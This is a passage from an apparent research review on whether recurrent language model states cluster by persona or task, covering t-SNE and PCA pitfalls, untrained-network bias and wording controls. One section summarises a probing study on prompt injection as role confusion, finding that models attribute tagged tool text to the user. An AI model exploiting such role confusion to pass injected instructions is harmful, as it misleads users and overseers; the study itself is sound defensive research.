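They also ran a test that does not depend on a picture. They built a library of ten states per task, each from a list of 32 examples. Then they gave the model a shorter list of new examples and searched the library for the state most similar to the one it produced. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With two examples in the new list, the closest state was reliably from the right task, and for some tasks one example was enough. The main experiments used six tasks, so guessing would succeed about one time in six.

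This is better evidence than the plot. The comparison uses the whole state of the layer, so t-SNE cannot have created the match. The library lists were up to 32 times as long as the new ones, so similar length doesn't explain the match. Since the lists shared no examples, the model could not have been just repeating a stored pair.

This result does not show that the states cluster by task, because each new state needs only one close neighbour from its own task, and the rest of that task's states could be scattered. Pióro and colleagues also did not look for the groups without labels, which is how k-means was used on the automata.

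Tasks the model could not learn also formed groups. These were versions of the original tasks with shuffled answers, so that a country might appear next to the wrong capital. They contain the same kinds of questions and answers as the originals, but no rule connects the questions to the answers. Pióro and colleagues take the grouping of unlearnable tasks as a sign that "the task essence can be easily decoded" from the state. But a shuffled list has no essence beyond the kinds of words in it and the fact that they don't match up, so its states most likely form a group because they reflect what the text looks like.

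This result differs from the one for automata, where strings that looked different had to end up together and the groups sharpened as the networks got better at the task. Here, lists for the same task look alike, and they group together whether or not the model can do the task. The equivalent for a persona would be storyteller prompts leaving similar states in a model that cannot tell a story.

Some comparisons within the set could show whether the state holds the rule or only reflects the vocabulary. If the shuffled country lists lay apart from the correct ones, the state would have to reflect whether the pairs match. Pióro and colleagues do not say whether they did. The answer in one other task is a word's first letter, and in another its second letter, both capitalised. These lists look almost identical, so separate groups would be fairly good evidence that the state holds the rule. But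 second letters are more often vowels, and the state could reflect that difference without holding the rule.

PCA showed much weaker groups than t-SNE did, so the directions in which the states vary most probably reflect something other than the task, like the long direction in the two rows of points on squared paper. The differences between tasks must be smaller, or spread over many directions, but consistent enough for nearest neighbours to share a task. Strong groups under PCA would have been easier to interpret as a dominant feature of the state.

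Pióro and colleagues also averaged states and measured the effect on the model's answers, which bears on whether the task information is causally used.

### Task and topic in later models

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for task information in several kinds of model, including Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts. They then added these averages to the same heads when the model was given a question without examples, and checked whether it did better. They measured the output of each head (the readout, in a recurrent layer), so their results are only indirect evidence about the recurrent state.

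On tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, the method helped Mamba but made little difference to Mamba-2. In the hybrid models, nearly all of the benefit came from the attention heads. What Pióro and colleagues found in Mamba may therefore not hold for newer designs. In a hybrid, the recurrent state might contain a readable trace of the task even if the model performs the task mainly through its attention layers.

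Evidence on topics in RWKV is less encouraging for using raw states. Hou and Yang (2026), in *EmbeddingRWKV*, wanted to search documents using RWKV states. They report that states taken directly from a pretrained model lose a significant amount of information, so they trained the model further to place matching texts close together and non-matching texts apart. The smallest version then performed about as well as transformer models of similar size on a standard set of text-matching and grouping tasks. However, the vectors they compared came from the model's outputs, and they kept the state for a later step that ranks the search results. Their work shows that RWKV can learn to organise texts by meaning, but plain distance between its states may not be very useful after ordinary pretraining.

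Two studies of small transformers with known tasks suggest what the groups might look like when a model has to infer its task from the text, but they offer only hypotheses about recurrent states. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the model read sequences generated by different random processes. When a model was trained on 64 processes, the vectors for different processes became easier to separate during training, and the information they held about which process had generated the sequence rose towards the maximum of six bits. A linear decoding analysis indicated that the vectors represent how probable each process is, given the sequence so far.

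*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a matching geometry, in which each task has its own vector and the activations after a short text lie at a weighted average of these vectors. If the text so far makes one task 70% likely and another 30%, the activations would lie between the two vectors, closer to the first. As the text gets longer, the activations settle near a single task's vector.

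If recurrent states behave this way, whether they cluster depends on how clear the prompt is. An explicit instruction such as "act as a Linux terminal" should produce tight groups, while a conversation that only hints at a role should produce states spread between those groups. An experiment that used only explicit prompts would then overstate how clustered the states are in ordinary use.

### From automata to personas

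The automaton experiments show that recurrent networks can develop states that group by meaning, even when the inputs look nothing alike. But the task favours this result, because a network cannot keep classifying strings correctly unless it tracks the automaton's state in some form. A language model can predict many of the next words in a text without tracking who is supposed to be speaking. Training therefore probably puts less pressure on it to keep personas distinct, and that pressure competes with the need to hold other information in the state.

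There may also be no finite list of groups to find. Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can represent an automaton's states as regions of their state space, but can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To process this language, a network has to keep a count, which is more naturally represented as a position along a path than as membership of a cluster. Some aspects of a persona, such as how formal or cheerful it is, could easily be represented the same way.

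The definition Kolen used could in principle be applied to personas. By this strict definition, two prompts call for the same persona if the model would respond alike to whatever comes next. Researchers could check this for a pair of states by feeding both the same continuations and comparing the predictions. Xiao and Pióro and colleagues instead grouped states by the text that produced them, so a match with their groups is weaker evidence of what the model will do.

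If each persona is split across several clusters, as automaton states are, a search for four clusters in Xiao's four categories could fail even if the states were well organised. Allowing eight times as many clusters, as Muškardin and colleagues did, would mean 32 clusters for the 23 prompts in Xiao's appendix. Each prompt could then have its own cluster, and the result would be perfect however the states were organised. A fair test would need hundreds of prompts for each role.

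## What can a two-dimensional plot show about clusters?

Much of the evidence so far comes from two-dimensional plots. Xiao used t-SNE to argue that states form groups, as did Pióro and colleagues, who saw much weaker groups when they used PCA. The two methods can give different results because PCA keeps the directions in which the states vary most, while t-SNE keeps near neighbours close together. Mathematicians have also proved several results about t-SNE that limit what anyone can infer from its plots.

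### What PCA keeps

PCA works in three steps:

1. Subtract the average of all the states from each one.
2. Find the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.
3. Plot each state by its coordinates along the first two directions.

In the earlier example of two rows of points on squared paper, group A is at height 0, group B is at height 1, and both have points at horizontal positions 0, 4, 8 and 12. The variance is 20 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so the first direction, which is horizontal, holds 98.8% of the total. A plot of that direction alone would put every point of A on top of a point of B. Real hidden states have thousands of directions, and if the two with the most variance are unrelated to persona, a two-dimensional plot of them can hide persona clusters in the same way.

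A gap in a PCA plot is more informative than an overlap. Projecting points onto two dimensions can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. Groups that are apart in the plot are therefore at least as far apart in the full space, but groups that overlap may still be separate in a direction the plot leaves out.

The share of the variance captured by a plot's two axes gives some idea of how much the plot leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes plots of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each turned into 768 numbers by a language model. The first two principal components captured 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. A t-SNE plot of the same data showed many clusters, some on topics as narrow as individual countries.

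### How t-SNE draws its map

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each state $x_i$, the probability of picking $x_j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood of $x_i$ reaches. Users set it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i$ is the entropy of these probabilities in bits. The perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours each state has. If a state's probability is split evenly among 8 others, its perplexity is 8. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ for each state until the perplexity matches the chosen value. According to van der Maaten and Hinton, typical perplexities are between 5 and 50.

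Next, t-SNE combines the two probabilities for each pair into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of states. It places a point on the page for each state, usually at random. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance on the page between the points for states $i$ and $j$, that pair gets a weight $w_{ij}$, and its share of the total weight is the matching probability $q_{ij}$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\text{sum of all the weights}}$$

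It then moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Drawing close neighbours far apart adds a lot to $C$, while drawing distant states close together adds little.

The formulas for $p$ and $q$ differ because a page has too little room to preserve all the distances in the full space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a page only three can. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) took ten equally spaced clusters in ten dimensions and arranged them on a page to match the original distances as well as possible. The clusters formed a ring with room for only about four of them, so they overlapped. In t-SNE, $q$ falls off much more slowly with distance than $p$ does, which turns moderate distances in the full space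 into long ones on the page. This makes room for the clusters, but some of the white space between them then comes from the method.

Most implementations also use "early exaggeration", which multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant for the first part of the run (van der Maaten and Hinton used 4). Neighbours then form tight clumps that can easily move past one another.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures clustering without a picture. For each state, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group, and let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

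$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over all states. For the leftmost point in row A, $a$ is $(4 + 8 + 12)/3 = 8$ and $b$ is $(1 + 4.12 + 8.06 + 12.04)/4 = 6.3$, so its score is $(6.3 - 8)/8 = -0.21$.

The silhouette score needs only distances and labels, so it works just as well in 49,152 dimensions as in two. Researchers should compute it in the original space, because a score computed from t-SNE coordinates measures only how well the clusters separate in the plot.

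### What well-separated clusters guarantee

If the data contain clear clusters, t-SNE should show them. Shaham and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*, proved an early result of this kind for the best layout under SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE. The algorithm might never reach that layout, so later work studied how the points move as the algorithm runs.

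Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that during early exaggeration each cluster shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball in the plot. Two clusters could still land in the same place, though this is extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, addressed this by also tracking the centres of the clusters. They proved that t-SNE very probably shows every cluster separately if distances within a cluster are nearly equal and squared distances between clusters are larger by a factor of $1 + \gamma \log n$, where $\gamma$ also measures how unequal the distances within a cluster may be.

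These conditions allow very faint clusters. For round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, Arora and colleagues require the centres to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although a typical point lies $d^{1/2}$ from its own centre. For the 49,152 dimensions of one RWKV-7 0.1B layer, those distances are about 15 and 222. A point is then only about 0.1% closer to members of its own cluster than to members of the other, and the silhouette score is about 0.001. t-SNE can find clusters like these, but the plot doesn't show how faint they are. The theorem also assumes many points, so its guarantee doesn't cover a few dozen prompts.

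Linderman and Steinerberger conclude that if the data are clustered and a t-SNE plot made with strong exaggeration shows $k$ clusters, then the data contain $k$ clusters. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is in doubt for persona states. Linderman and Steinerberger also define "clustered" by the probabilities $p_{ij}$, and very different sets of distances can produce the same probabilities.

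### Why the same plot can come from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that clear clusters in a t-SNE plot do not imply clear clusters in the data. For any data set with a positive silhouette score, they can construct another whose score is as close to zero as they like. At every perplexity, t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both data sets. With two groups of equal size, the same plot, with a perfect silhouette score of 1, can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

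The reason is that adding the same constant to every squared distance makes no difference to t-SNE. Suppose that there are twenty states in two groups of ten. Each state has a private coordinate, where its value is 1 and every other state's value is 0. There is also a group coordinate, which is 0 for everything in group A and $\sqrt{2}$ for everything in group B. Two states in the same group differ only in their private coordinates, so their squared distance is $1 + 1 = 2$. Two states in different groups also differ in the group coordinate, so theirs is 4. The distances are therefore 1.41 and 2, and the silhouette score is

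$$\frac{2 - 1.41}{2} \approx 0.29$$

Now increase the private values from 1 to $\sqrt{51}$, or about 7.1, and leave the group coordinate as it was. The squared distances become 102 and 104, and the distances 10.10 and 10.20. The silhouette score falls to

$$\frac{10.20 - 10.10}{10.20} \approx 0.01$$

In the original data with $\sigma_i = 1$, each state in the same group has weight $e^{-1}$ in the formula for $p_{j|i}$, and each state in the other group has weight $e^{-2}$. After the change, the weights are $e^{-51}$ and $e^{-52}$. These are the old weights multiplied by $e^{-50}$, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Each state has nine others in its own group and ten in the other, so in both data sets the probability of picking a neighbour from its own group is

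$$\frac{9e^{-1}}{9e^{-1} + 10e^{-2}} \approx 0.71$$

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 17. If the user chooses 10 instead, $\sigma_i$ shrinks and the probability rises to 0.98, again in both data sets. The rest of t-SNE depends only on these probabilities, so it draws the same plot for both data sets if it starts from the same positions.

In a set of persona states, the group coordinate could be the shift a role adds, and the private coordinates could be everything specific to one prompt. The t-SNE plot could look the same whether the role accounts for much of the difference between states or almost none.

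The groups in this example still exist after the change. Each state's nine nearest neighbours are the other nine members of its group, but the plot hides how weak the grouping is. Bergam and colleagues also proved that every plot t-SNE can produce, clustered or not, can come from states that are almost exactly the same distance apart. In their demonstration with 200 nearly equidistant points, changing the squared distances by about 1% led to strikingly different plots. A plot of nearly equidistant states can therefore depend on very small differences. They chose those changes deliberately, however, so the result does not show that random variation usually produces convincing clusters.

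A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. Then they added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the average than to one another, so the added point becomes their nearest neighbour. An instruction that assigns no particular role might produce a hidden state near the average of the others, although nobody seems to have checked.

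t-SNE can also hide outliers, because it cannot place one point extremely far from the rest, however far away it really is. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. A prompt unlike all the others could therefore appear at the edge of a group and look like part of it.

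UMAP is a newer method that, like t-SNE, pulls neighbours together on the page and pushes other points apart. De Bodt and colleagues explain that its attraction is stronger, which makes clusters look more compact, so a cleaner gap in a UMAP plot is not stronger evidence of separate clusters. Bergam and colleagues found that a single point at the average disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but that UMAP was just as unstable on nearly equidistant points. They also found that it drew similar clusters for real cell data and for a version of that data with much weaker separation. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against taking patterns in UMAP plots at face value.

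A better drawing method would not remove the problem entirely. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) considers all the ways that $n$ points could be neighbours of one another. In the overwhelming majority of them, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows with $\log n$. With enough points, any two-dimensional plot of such a pattern will place some neighbours far apart or some non-neighbours close together.

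### A few dozen states in 49,152 dimensions

Persona states are a hard case for these methods because there are so few of them in so many dimensions. Suppose the entries of each state were independent random numbers from the same normal distribution. The squared distance between two states would then be a sum of $D$ independent terms, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Random variations in the terms partly cancel out, so the squared distance would typically vary by a fraction $\sqrt{2/D}$ of its average. That is 10% in 200 dimensions and 0.6% in 49,152.

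The entries of real states are not independent, so real distances probably vary more than this. It is easy to measure how much more, but a t-SNE plot won't show it. If the states turn out to be nearly equidistant, they are in the range where Bergam and colleagues found the plots unstable.

Having few states also limits the perplexity, which cannot exceed $n - 1$ for $n$ states. With the 23 prompts in Xiao's appendix, the limit would be 22, below the common default of 30. Low values can make random data look clustered. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, plotted 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2 the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters, while at 30 the points were spread evenly. A simple precaution for persona states is to plot the same number of random points with the same settings and see whether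 they also form clusters.

With so few states, a flat boundary exists for almost any labelling, and three points in a plane show why. Take $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and give each one of two labels. If both labels appear, one point must differ from the other two, and there is always a line that cuts it off:

- $x + y = 0.5$ separates $(0,0)$ from the others.
- $x = 0.5$ separates $(1,0)$.
- $y = 0.5$ separates $(0,1)$.

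This works because a linear function $f(x,y) = b + w_1 x + w_2 y$ takes the values $b$, $b + w_1$ and $b + w_2$ at the three points. We can choose $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ to produce any three values, so we can make $f$ positive at the points with one label and negative at the points with the other. The boundary is where $f = 0$.

A linear classifier for 23 states in 49,152 dimensions has 49,153 adjustable numbers and only 23 labels to match. It can fit all 8,388,608 ways of giving the states two labels, unless some of the states line up in a special way, such as three on one line.

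A linear projection can use one such function for the horizontal position and another for the vertical, which lets it put the 23 states anywhere on the page, including in four neat clusters that match any chosen labels. With only 23 states, a projection fitted to the labels is therefore not evidence of clusters unless it also sorts new states correctly. PCA and t-SNE don't use labels, so they avoid this particular problem.

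### The case for using plots anyway

Biologists have argued for years about what two-dimensional plots can show, because t-SNE and UMAP plots are very common in studies of single cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that such plots are of limited use even for exploring data. They built a method that forces any data set into the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances, the elephant did as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

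*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) confirmed those numbers but argued that they measure the wrong thing. People use these plots to see which cells belong together, so Lause and colleagues checked each cell's neighbours instead. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of three data sets, more than 90% of a cell's neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. The t-SNE and UMAP plots kept fewer than 40% of the exact nearest neighbours, but the cells that replaced them tended to be close in the original data too. Many of the cell types had come from clustering, which could have biased the comparison, so the researchers repeated it on simulated cells of known types and reached the same conclusion.

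This reply also applies to the silhouette score. Lause and colleagues found much higher scores in two-dimensional plots than in the full space. This looks like the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe, but Lause and colleagues suggest that the full-space distances may be at fault, because distances in so many dimensions are all similar. The example with twenty states supports both sides. Its silhouette score of 0.01 fairly describes how little the groups affect the overall distances, yet every state's nearest neighbours belong to its own group. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring an added constant may help t-SNE to filter out noise. A low silhouette score in the full space therefore does not rule out persona groups.

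The defence is weaker for data that vary gradually. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue. Methods designed for continuous data showed the progression, but t-SNE broke it into separate clusters. In plots of human genomes, someone whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster rather than between the two. A prompt that blends a teacher with a storyteller could likewise appear inside one cluster, and a gradual trait such as formality could look like a set of distinct personas.

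Lause and colleagues agree with the critics that distances in these plots are unreliable and that anything a plot suggests needs checking in the original data. They recommend using the plots to generate hypotheses. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers frequently also use such plots to confirm ideas, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations.

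### What to report beside a plot

The most useful addition to the plot is a set of distances measured in the full space. The average distances within and between groups would distinguish a case where they are 1.41 and 2 from one where they are 10.10 and 10.20. The share of states whose nearest neighbour has the same label would show whether a weak grouping is at least consistent. A permutation test, which repeats the measurement with shuffled labels, would help show whether a silhouette score of 0.01 is more than chance. Coda and colleagues suggest clustering the data in the full space before plotting it, so that the plotting method cannot create the groups.

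A single t-SNE plot is also not enough. For 23 states, a reasonable set might use perplexities of 5, 10 and 20, with several random starts for each. A study should show all of them, because de Bodt and colleagues cite research in which people preferred plots with clearly separated classes, and someone choosing one plot from many could easily do the same. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in picking the best of several runs, but they were thinking of plots that help people to explore data. The choice matters much more when the plot is the evidence. Wattenberg and colleagues also found that the distances between well-separated clusters may mean nothing, so if programmers and system administrators form neighbouring clusters, their states are not necessarily similar.

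A PCA plot complements a t-SNE plot well if each axis is labelled with its share of the variance. In the example with twenty states, the first direction separates the two groups perfectly before and after the change. But its share of the variance falls from 38% to 6%, barely above the 5% in each of the other directions. The axis label shows this drop, while the t-SNE plot hides it. With few states, a set of PCA plots can show all the variation between them. Any 23 states fit exactly into 22 dimensions, so 11 plots of two directions each would be enough.

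## Could the wording or the architecture produce the clusters?

Even if states from similar persona prompts lie close together in the full space, and not just in a plot, personas may not be the cause. Prompts for similar roles tend to share words, format and length, so the states could be grouping by text. Recurrent networks also sort their inputs to some extent before any training, so the architecture could produce groups by itself.

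### Groups in a network that has learned nothing

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a two-unit network random weights and never trained it. Kolen then fed it every string of up to eight letters from the Reber grammar, a five-state machine that generates strings of letters. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had trained their network on the same grammar. The hidden states formed clusters according to the last two letters. In this grammar, those letters also determine the machine's current state, so the clusters matched the grammar without any training.

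A "network" with a single number as its state is enough to show why. Let the state start at 0 and follow the rule

$$s_t = 0.4\, s_{t-1} + x_t$$

where each input $x_t$ is 0 or 1. The inputs 1, 0, 1 produce the states 1, 0.4 and 1.16. However long the sequence, the state never exceeds $1/(1 - 0.4) \approx 1.67$. After a 0 it is 0.4 times the previous state, so it lies between 0 and 0.67. After a 1 it lies between 1 and 1.67. No state ever falls in the gap between 0.67 and 1. Each group also splits in the same way by the input before last:

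| Last two inputs | Range of the state |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 to 0.27 |
| 1, 0 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 0, 1 | 1.00 to 1.27 |
| 1, 1 | 1.40 to 1.67 |

If the inputs are coin tosses, two states with the same last input are 0.25 apart on average, and two with different last inputs are 1 apart. The silhouette score is about 0.74, which most people would call strong clustering.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková give the general argument in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Suppose every input shrinks the distance between any two states to at most $C$ times what it was, where $C < 1$. Then two sequences that end in the same $n$ inputs lead to states separated by at most $C^n$ times the width of the whole state space. In the example, five shared inputs bring the states within $0.4^5 \times 1.67 \approx 0.017$ of each other, whatever came before. Ordinary recurrent networks behave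 like this when their weights are small, and researchers usually start training with small weights. Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that a machine that looks only at a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate such a network to any desired accuracy.

These groups can be useful for prediction. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková ran k-means on the states of untrained 16-unit networks, counted which symbols followed each cluster, and used the counts to predict new symbols. One test sequence came from the changing output of a laser. The other came from an artificial language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, so a network must remember the first half to predict the second. In the table, 0 means perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing among the four symbols.

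| Predictor | Laser | Mirrored language |
|---|---|---|
| Model that looks only at recent symbols | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The untrained clusters improved on guessing by about 97% as much as the trained ones did on the laser data, and by about 65% as much on the mirrored language. Training mattered more when the task required information from further back in the sequence.

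A state saved right after a persona prompt is closer to the laser case, because all the relevant text is recent. Xiao saved states at this point, so an untrained RWKV-7 might produce some of the same groups. A persona set a thousand tokens earlier would be a much harder test for an untrained network.

In the networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, the clusters matched the automaton's states better as accuracy rose, so learning contributed a lot. Kolen's description of a network's clustering as "a property independent of its training" is therefore too strong as a general claim. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén's *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* recommends predictors built from untrained networks as the standard baseline for measuring what training adds.

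### From recent inputs to topics

Grouping by the last word or two would not produce a cluster of cooking texts. Slower fading can. Replace the inputs 0 and 1 with word vectors $e_t$, multiply each by a random matrix $W$, and let the old state fade by a factor $\lambda$. The state is then

$$h_t = W e_t + \lambda W e_{t-1} + \lambda^2 W e_{t-2} + \dots$$

This is a fading sum of word vectors. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the last three words carry about 94% of the total weight in a long text. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a word 100 places back counts 37% as much as the latest one, so the state is close to an average over the last few hundred words. Two recipes contain many of the same or related words, so their averages are similar, and a random $W$ with enough rows roughly preserves distances. The states for recipes will therefore lie closer to one another than to the states for legal contracts, even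 though the recurrence has learned nothing about recipes.

The matrix states of linear-recurrent models work in much the same way. In the first layer, the product $v_t k_t^\top$ depends almost entirely on the current token, so with random weights the state is again roughly a fading sum with one term per token. (Models that erase old content under a key depart from this somewhat.)

If the word vectors are random too, "oven" is no closer to "saucepan" than to "plaintiff", and only repeated words bring texts together. Repeated words would still be enough to group Xiao's nearly identical Linux and JavaScript prompts. If the word vectors come from a trained model, related words also bring texts together.

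Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, passed trained word vectors through random projections or random recurrent networks and trained only a simple classifier on the result. Over ten tasks, such as detecting sentiment and sorting questions by type, the best random networks came within 1.7 points on average of InferSent, a recurrent sentence encoder trained on labelled data. They also did slightly better than SkipThought, which took about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word vectors. These scores measure how well a classifier can decode the categories, not whether the representations form clusters. The random networks also pooled information from every position in the sentence, which preserves early words better than a state that fades as the sentence goes on.

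Results from a pretrained Mamba fit the same pattern. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports results for a 130-million-parameter version from probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe on what the paper calls the final state identified the sentiment of sentences with 79.0% accuracy. Wieting and Kiela got 80.0% on a version of the same test by pooling word vectors with no recurrence. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but identifying sentiment in the Mamba test may require little more than knowing which words appeared. On a test of grammatical acceptability, which depends more on how words combine, the probe labelled all 1,043 sentences acceptable. A training failure could also explain that result, though all three runs ended the same way.

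### Holding the wording still

Researchers have separated wording from personality or role in at least three ways. The three studies below measured activations other than the recurrent state, mostly the residual stream, so they are mainly useful here as examples of how to run the control on recurrent states.

One way to test whether wording produces the clusters is to reword the text. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features related to the Big Five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each trait, they prepared 500 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair described the same situation, but one reaction was high in the trait and the other low. They selected a feature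 that was active in many more texts of one kind than the other, then changed the vocabulary and sentence structure and counted again how many texts of each kind activated it.

| Trait | Difference in active texts, original | Difference after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

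All five stayed above the researchers' threshold of 80, and three hardly changed. Neuroticism lost 45% of its difference and openness 28%, so the original wording probably mattered a good deal for those two. (Some loss is likely anyway, since the features were selected on the original texts.)

Rewording rules out a match on particular words, but not on the kind of words used. "Comforted" and "consoled" have similar trained word vectors, so a fading sum of those vectors would also pass this test.

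The opposite approach is to keep the text the same and change the role, meaning who or what the text comes from in a conversation. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five roles: the system instructions, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool. Chat models mark these roles with tags, but in real conversations each role also has its own style, so a probe trained on them could learn the style, the tag or both. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag. They then trained linear probes on 1,250 sequences per model to predict the tag from the activation at each token. Since the text was identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

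They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with everything wrapped in user tags. The researchers also wrapped the user's text in tool tags in 200 real conversations. Across four models, the probes still gave that text a 76–88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

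The effects of tag and style lie largely along the same directions, and style usually has the stronger effect. The experiment doesn't quite show, as Ye and colleagues conclude, that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space". Style did not vary with the tag in the training text, so training did not teach the probes to ignore style. A probe trained on every combination of style and tag might still detect the tag.

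Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, removed wording from the activations instead of the text. They tried to make four open models take more or less risk using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. They also built twelve "shortcut" directions for superficial features such as task wording, large quantities and response format, and subtracted the part of each steering vector that lay along these directions. For example, if a steering vector is (3, 4) and the shortcut direction is (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 4).

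The vectors built from instructions, such as one to flip as many cards as possible in a card game, kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and most of the loss came from the quantity cues. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the game kept 74%. The instruction vectors largely reflected a tendency to pick big numbers, although they had looked like a disposition to take risks.

### A role described and a role adopted

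Even perfect control of the wording would not distinguish a role that the prompt mentions from one that the model has taken on. The risk study shows that description and behaviour can differ widely. Kocielnik and colleagues derived some steering vectors from descriptions of people, either as risk-takers or through general personality traits, and compared their effects with those of random vectors. The vectors from descriptions had no clear effect on how much risk the model took in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and behavioural task. They did clearly affect the model's answers to questionnaires about its own personality and willingness to take risks in 31 of 40 combinations. Vectors derived from the models' own choices clearly affected behaviour in all 16 combinations tested, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

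A direction can therefore separate descriptions of bold people from descriptions of cautious people, still do so when the wording changes, and alter the model's self-descriptions without affecting its decisions. The same could be true of persona clusters such as Xiao's.

A simple test would compare the hidden states produced by four kinds of text for each role: an instruction to adopt it, an instruction not to adopt it, a passage about someone who has it, and a few exchanges in which the model has already been responding that way without the role being named. If the three texts that mention the role cluster together, apart from the exchanges, the state reflects mention of the role. If the instruction to adopt the role clusters with the exchanges, apart from the other two, a reasonable explanation is that the state reflects something closer to adoption.

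### Is the wording part of the role?

A defender of the persona clusters could object that these controls are too strict. A language model learns what poets are like from texts in which poets use certain words. It therefore infers the role from the wording, and a control that removed every trace of wording would also remove the role.

This argument has considerable merit. In the experiments with tags, untagged reasoning-style text shifted the probe's reading by almost the same amount as correctly tagged reasoning did. In the card game, flipping more cards means taking more risk, and Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the quantity cues may express part of the intended behaviour. Their figure of 32% could therefore understate how much of the effect was about risk.

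But the objection shows only that wording could be part of a learned role. A running sum of word vectors in which earlier words fade also groups poets' prompts together, and it contains no roles. Comparing trained and untrained models on the same prompts is fairer than trying to remove the wording, because both models receive the same words. Any extra grouping in the trained model comes from something it learned, though that could be topic as easily as role.

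Prompts in which style and role conflict would test the objection more directly. Write the instruction for a Linux terminal in verse, for example, and see where its state lies and how the model responds:

- If the state lies with the poetry prompts and the model answers in verse, the wording has helped to set the role, as the objection predicts.
- If the state lies with the poetry prompts but the model answers like a terminal, the clusters follow the text and miss the role.
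- If the state lies with the other terminal prompts and the model answers like a terminal, the grouping has survived a large change of style.

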